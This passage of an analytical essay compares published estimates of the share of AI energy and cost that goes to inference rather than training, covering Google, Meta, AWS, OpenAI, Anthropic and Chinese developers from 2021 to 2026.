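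Unlike Meta's 70%, Google's share can be converted into an absolute amount of energy. Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2020. If the April week was typical, machine learning used 1.5 to 2.3 TWh of that, including 0.9 to 1.4 TWh for inference.

Google's figures cover only one week each April, which is a small sample, but no single training run at Google was big enough to distort them. Training GLaM, the largest language model trained in 2021 according to Patterson and colleagues, used 0.004% of Google's annual energy, or roughly 600 megawatt-hours. If the whole run had taken place in one of the April weeks, it would have added at most about 2% to that week's machine learning energy and lowered the inference share by about one percentage point.

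### Which way the errors run

Patterson and colleagues warn that their numbers are probably too high, and most of the reasons they give would inflate inference in particular. Some of the libraries in the CPU estimate also do work unrelated to machine learning, all of which counts as inference. The CPUs that control TPUs and GPUs may also be counted twice, once in the accelerator measurements and again in the profiling, and the second count always goes to inference, even if the machine was training a model.

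Some GPU energy also went to graphics. The paper does not say whether this energy was counted under training or inference, so it could have raised or lowered the share.

Errors in the CPU estimate can change the inference share only by a limited amount. Since most inference ran on TPUs and GPUs, the CPU estimate should be less than half of the inference energy, or under 30 of every 100 units of machine learning energy (assuming that "most" refers to energy). Suppose it was 20 units and a quarter of it was not inference. Removing those 5 units would leave inference with 55 of 95 units, or 58%. To bring inference down to half of the total, 20 units would have to be removed, which seems unlikely because that is at least two thirds of the CPU estimate.

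Other choices may have made inference look smaller. The profiling counts the time that servers spend in inference libraries, but a server that ranks search results also has to fetch data for the model and stay available for the next request. Patterson and colleagues don't explain how much of this they included. They also left out inference on users' phones. They estimate that machine learning on all the world's phones used at most 0.4 TWh in 2021, and adding all of it to Google's inference would raise the share to 68% at most.

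If Patterson and colleagues rounded to the nearest fifth, Google's true inference share could have been anywhere between 50% and 70%, and it could have moved by several points from year to year without changing the published split. It is also unclear how they counted chips that Google rents to cloud customers. "All TPUs and GPUs" should include them, but Google may not always know what customers use them for.

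### The four figures side by side

| | Period | Total divided | Phases counted | Method | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's fleet | Undated, published 2021–22 | Power capacity | Experimentation, training, inference | Not described | 70% |
| Meta's RM1 | Undated, published 2021–22 | Energy use of one model | Data processing, experimentation and training, inference | Not described | 40% |
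| AWS | Claimed since 2018 | Customers' costs | Depends on the wording | What customers told AWS | Up to 90% |
| Google | One April week in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021 | Energy use of the fleet | Training (including research and testing), inference | Energy measurements, plus profiling for CPUs | About 60% |

The shares range from 40% to 90%, but much of that range comes from the columns in the middle.

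### Putting Meta's figures on Google's basis

RM1, the recommendation model, differs most from Google only because its total includes data processing. Google measured accelerators and CPU inference, so its total leaves out the ordinary servers that store and prepare training data. Without data processing, inference's share of RM1's energy rises to the 58% given earlier, compared with Google's 60%. If Google had counted data processing, and it took the same 31% share as it did for RM1, Google's inference share would be 41%.

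The RM1 and Google figures probably match more closely than the evidence justifies, because RM1 is one model and Google's figure covers thousands of runs of all kinds. It is fairer to compare Google's figure with the mix of Meta's models worked out earlier, in which inference's share was between 52% and 59%. Google's figure is probably a little too high, so the two companies may have used similar shares of their energy for inference. Both were serving billions of people with models they also had to keep retraining.

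Meta's 70% is harder to adjust, because it measures capacity. By the conversion formula, it equals 60% of energy if inference machines draw 0.64 times as much of their capacity as training machines do:

0.70 × 0.64 / (0.70 × 0.64 + 0.30) = 60%

This ratio is believable. To estimate the emissions from manufacturing Meta's servers, Wu and colleagues assumed an average utilisation of 30% to 60%, based on what they had seen of training and inference at the company. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle machine draws 20% of its rated power. If inference machines were at the bottom of the utilisation range and training machines at the top, inference machines would average 44% of their rated power and training machines 68%. The ratio would be 0.65, and inference would take 60% of the energy.

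But Wu and colleagues do not say which machines were at which end of the range. If training machines were instead at 30% and inference machines at 60%, inference would take 78% of the energy. With the ratio of 0.43 that follows from Smith and colleagues' assumptions, it would take 50%. Meta's 70% is therefore compatible with Google's 60% but can't confirm it.

Google has never published a capacity split. If its inference machines, like Meta's, drew 0.64 times as large a share of their capacity as its other AI machines did, inference would have had 70% of Google's capacity, the same share as at Meta. With a ratio of 0.43, it would have had 78%.

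### Why Amazon's figure cannot be converted

Amazon's "up to 90%" can't be converted because it is an upper limit, not an actual share. Even an average across AWS customers would not be comparable with Google's figure, because many of them only adapt existing models, and their costs exclude the original training. Google and Meta trained most of their own models, so their totals include that training.

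In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $1 million training a model, and a hundred customers each spend $1,000 adapting it and $9,000 running it. Each customer could truthfully tell AWS that inference is 90% of its costs, but for the developer and customers combined, inference is $900,000 out of $2 million, or 45%.

### When energy can stand in for cost

One could at least compare Amazon's total with Google's if cost and energy always moved together, and there is some evidence that they do. Patterson and colleagues (2021) cite a Google analysis of four generations of TPUs, in which the correlation between a chip's rated power and its total cost of ownership was nearly perfect, at 0.99. Total cost of ownership includes yearly running costs such as electricity, and a share of what the company paid for the computers, cooling, power distribution and building.

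Rated power, though, is the most a chip is designed to draw, not what it uses, so the correlation ties cost to power capacity more than to energy. Recent data centre costs support this. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the company writes off the $38 billion over five years, operating expenses are 11% of the yearly cost. Over ten years, they are 19%. Electricity is only part of those expenses.

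Energy is a good substitute for cost when one company owns all the machines, pays about the same per watt for training and inference machines, and keeps both about equally busy. Google came fairly close to meeting the first two conditions, since it designed its own TPUs and used them for both jobs. If its inference machines were less busy than its training machines, inference made up a larger share of its costs than of its energy use. At the ratios used above, inference's share of costs would be 70% to 78%. Based on these rough numbers, a good part of the gap between Google's 60% and Amazon's 90% could come from comparing a share of energy with a share of costs.

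Meta's figure of 70% of capacity may be a reasonable guide to its hardware costs for the same reason. But the correlation comes from only four chips, all designed by Google, and Meta did much of its inference on CPUs, which may cost more or less per watt than GPUs.

None of this works for AWS customers, because they pay a rental price that includes Amazon's profit, and the price per watt varies by machine type.

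### Do the figures carry over to 2026?

Google has since published a much more detailed study of inference, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The researchers identified every model behind the assistant, including the small ones that route and classify prompts, measured electricity use at the power supplies of the machines running them, added overheads, and divided by the number of prompts. The study gives no training share because it excludes training, along with data storage. The researchers leave the measurement of training to future work.

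Readers can't calculate the share from the study either. It does not give the number of prompts, and multiplying the median by that number would not give the total, because a small fraction of prompts uses far more energy than the rest. The study also covers only one product, while most of Google's inference in 2021 was for services unrelated to chatbots.

Google reports that machines it kept ready but idle used about 10% of the energy per Gemini prompt, which bears on the conversion from capacity to energy. Under Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030, an inference server that was always either at full load or idle would use 44% of its energy while idle. Gemini's machines seem to be much busier than that. If other chatbots run the same way, inference's share of energy is closer to its share of capacity than it was at Meta around 2021.

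Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly because of better models. Changes this fast make an old split almost useless as a guide to the present. If the energy per prediction fell 33-fold at a company with Google's 60:40 split, while training and the number of predictions stayed the same, inference would drop from 60% to 4% of the total. It would stay at 60% only if people used the models 33 times as much.

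The way people use the models is also changing. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of inference energy, gives typical values of 0.34 watt-hours for a short chatbot answer, 4.7 for an answer from a reasoning model and 150 for a task given to a coding agent. One coding task therefore uses about as much energy as 440 short answers. Bahi notes that companies still rarely disclose such figures themselves, and the database does not cover training.

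The best recent evidence on the split comes from what AI developers spend. Epoch AI separates the cost of inference from that of research and development (R&D) computing, which covers final training runs, experiments, the generation of synthetic training data and basic research. For OpenAI in 2024, it estimates $5 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for inference, so inference was 26% of the total. This estimate assumes that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years, relies partly on projections for the last quarter, and leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Anthropic's share in 2025 was about 40%, according to an estimate based on press reports. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Inference was 21% of MiniMax's computing costs in the first nine months of 2025 ($38 million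 of $180 million) and 5% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year ($9 million of $192 million). These shares depend heavily on what counts as training. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's R&D computing went to the final training runs of models it released. If only those runs counted as training, inference would be 78% of OpenAI's total.

These shares are well below Google's 60%, but they don't show that inference's share has fallen since 2021. They are shares of cost, and the companies are young and spend heavily on their next model before the current one has many paying users. Google and Meta already had billions of users when they measured their splits.

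Spending has also grown so quickly that even the 2025 figures may be out of date. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its total for the first nine months of that year was $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 totals cover more than serving customers, and neither source divides them between training and inference.
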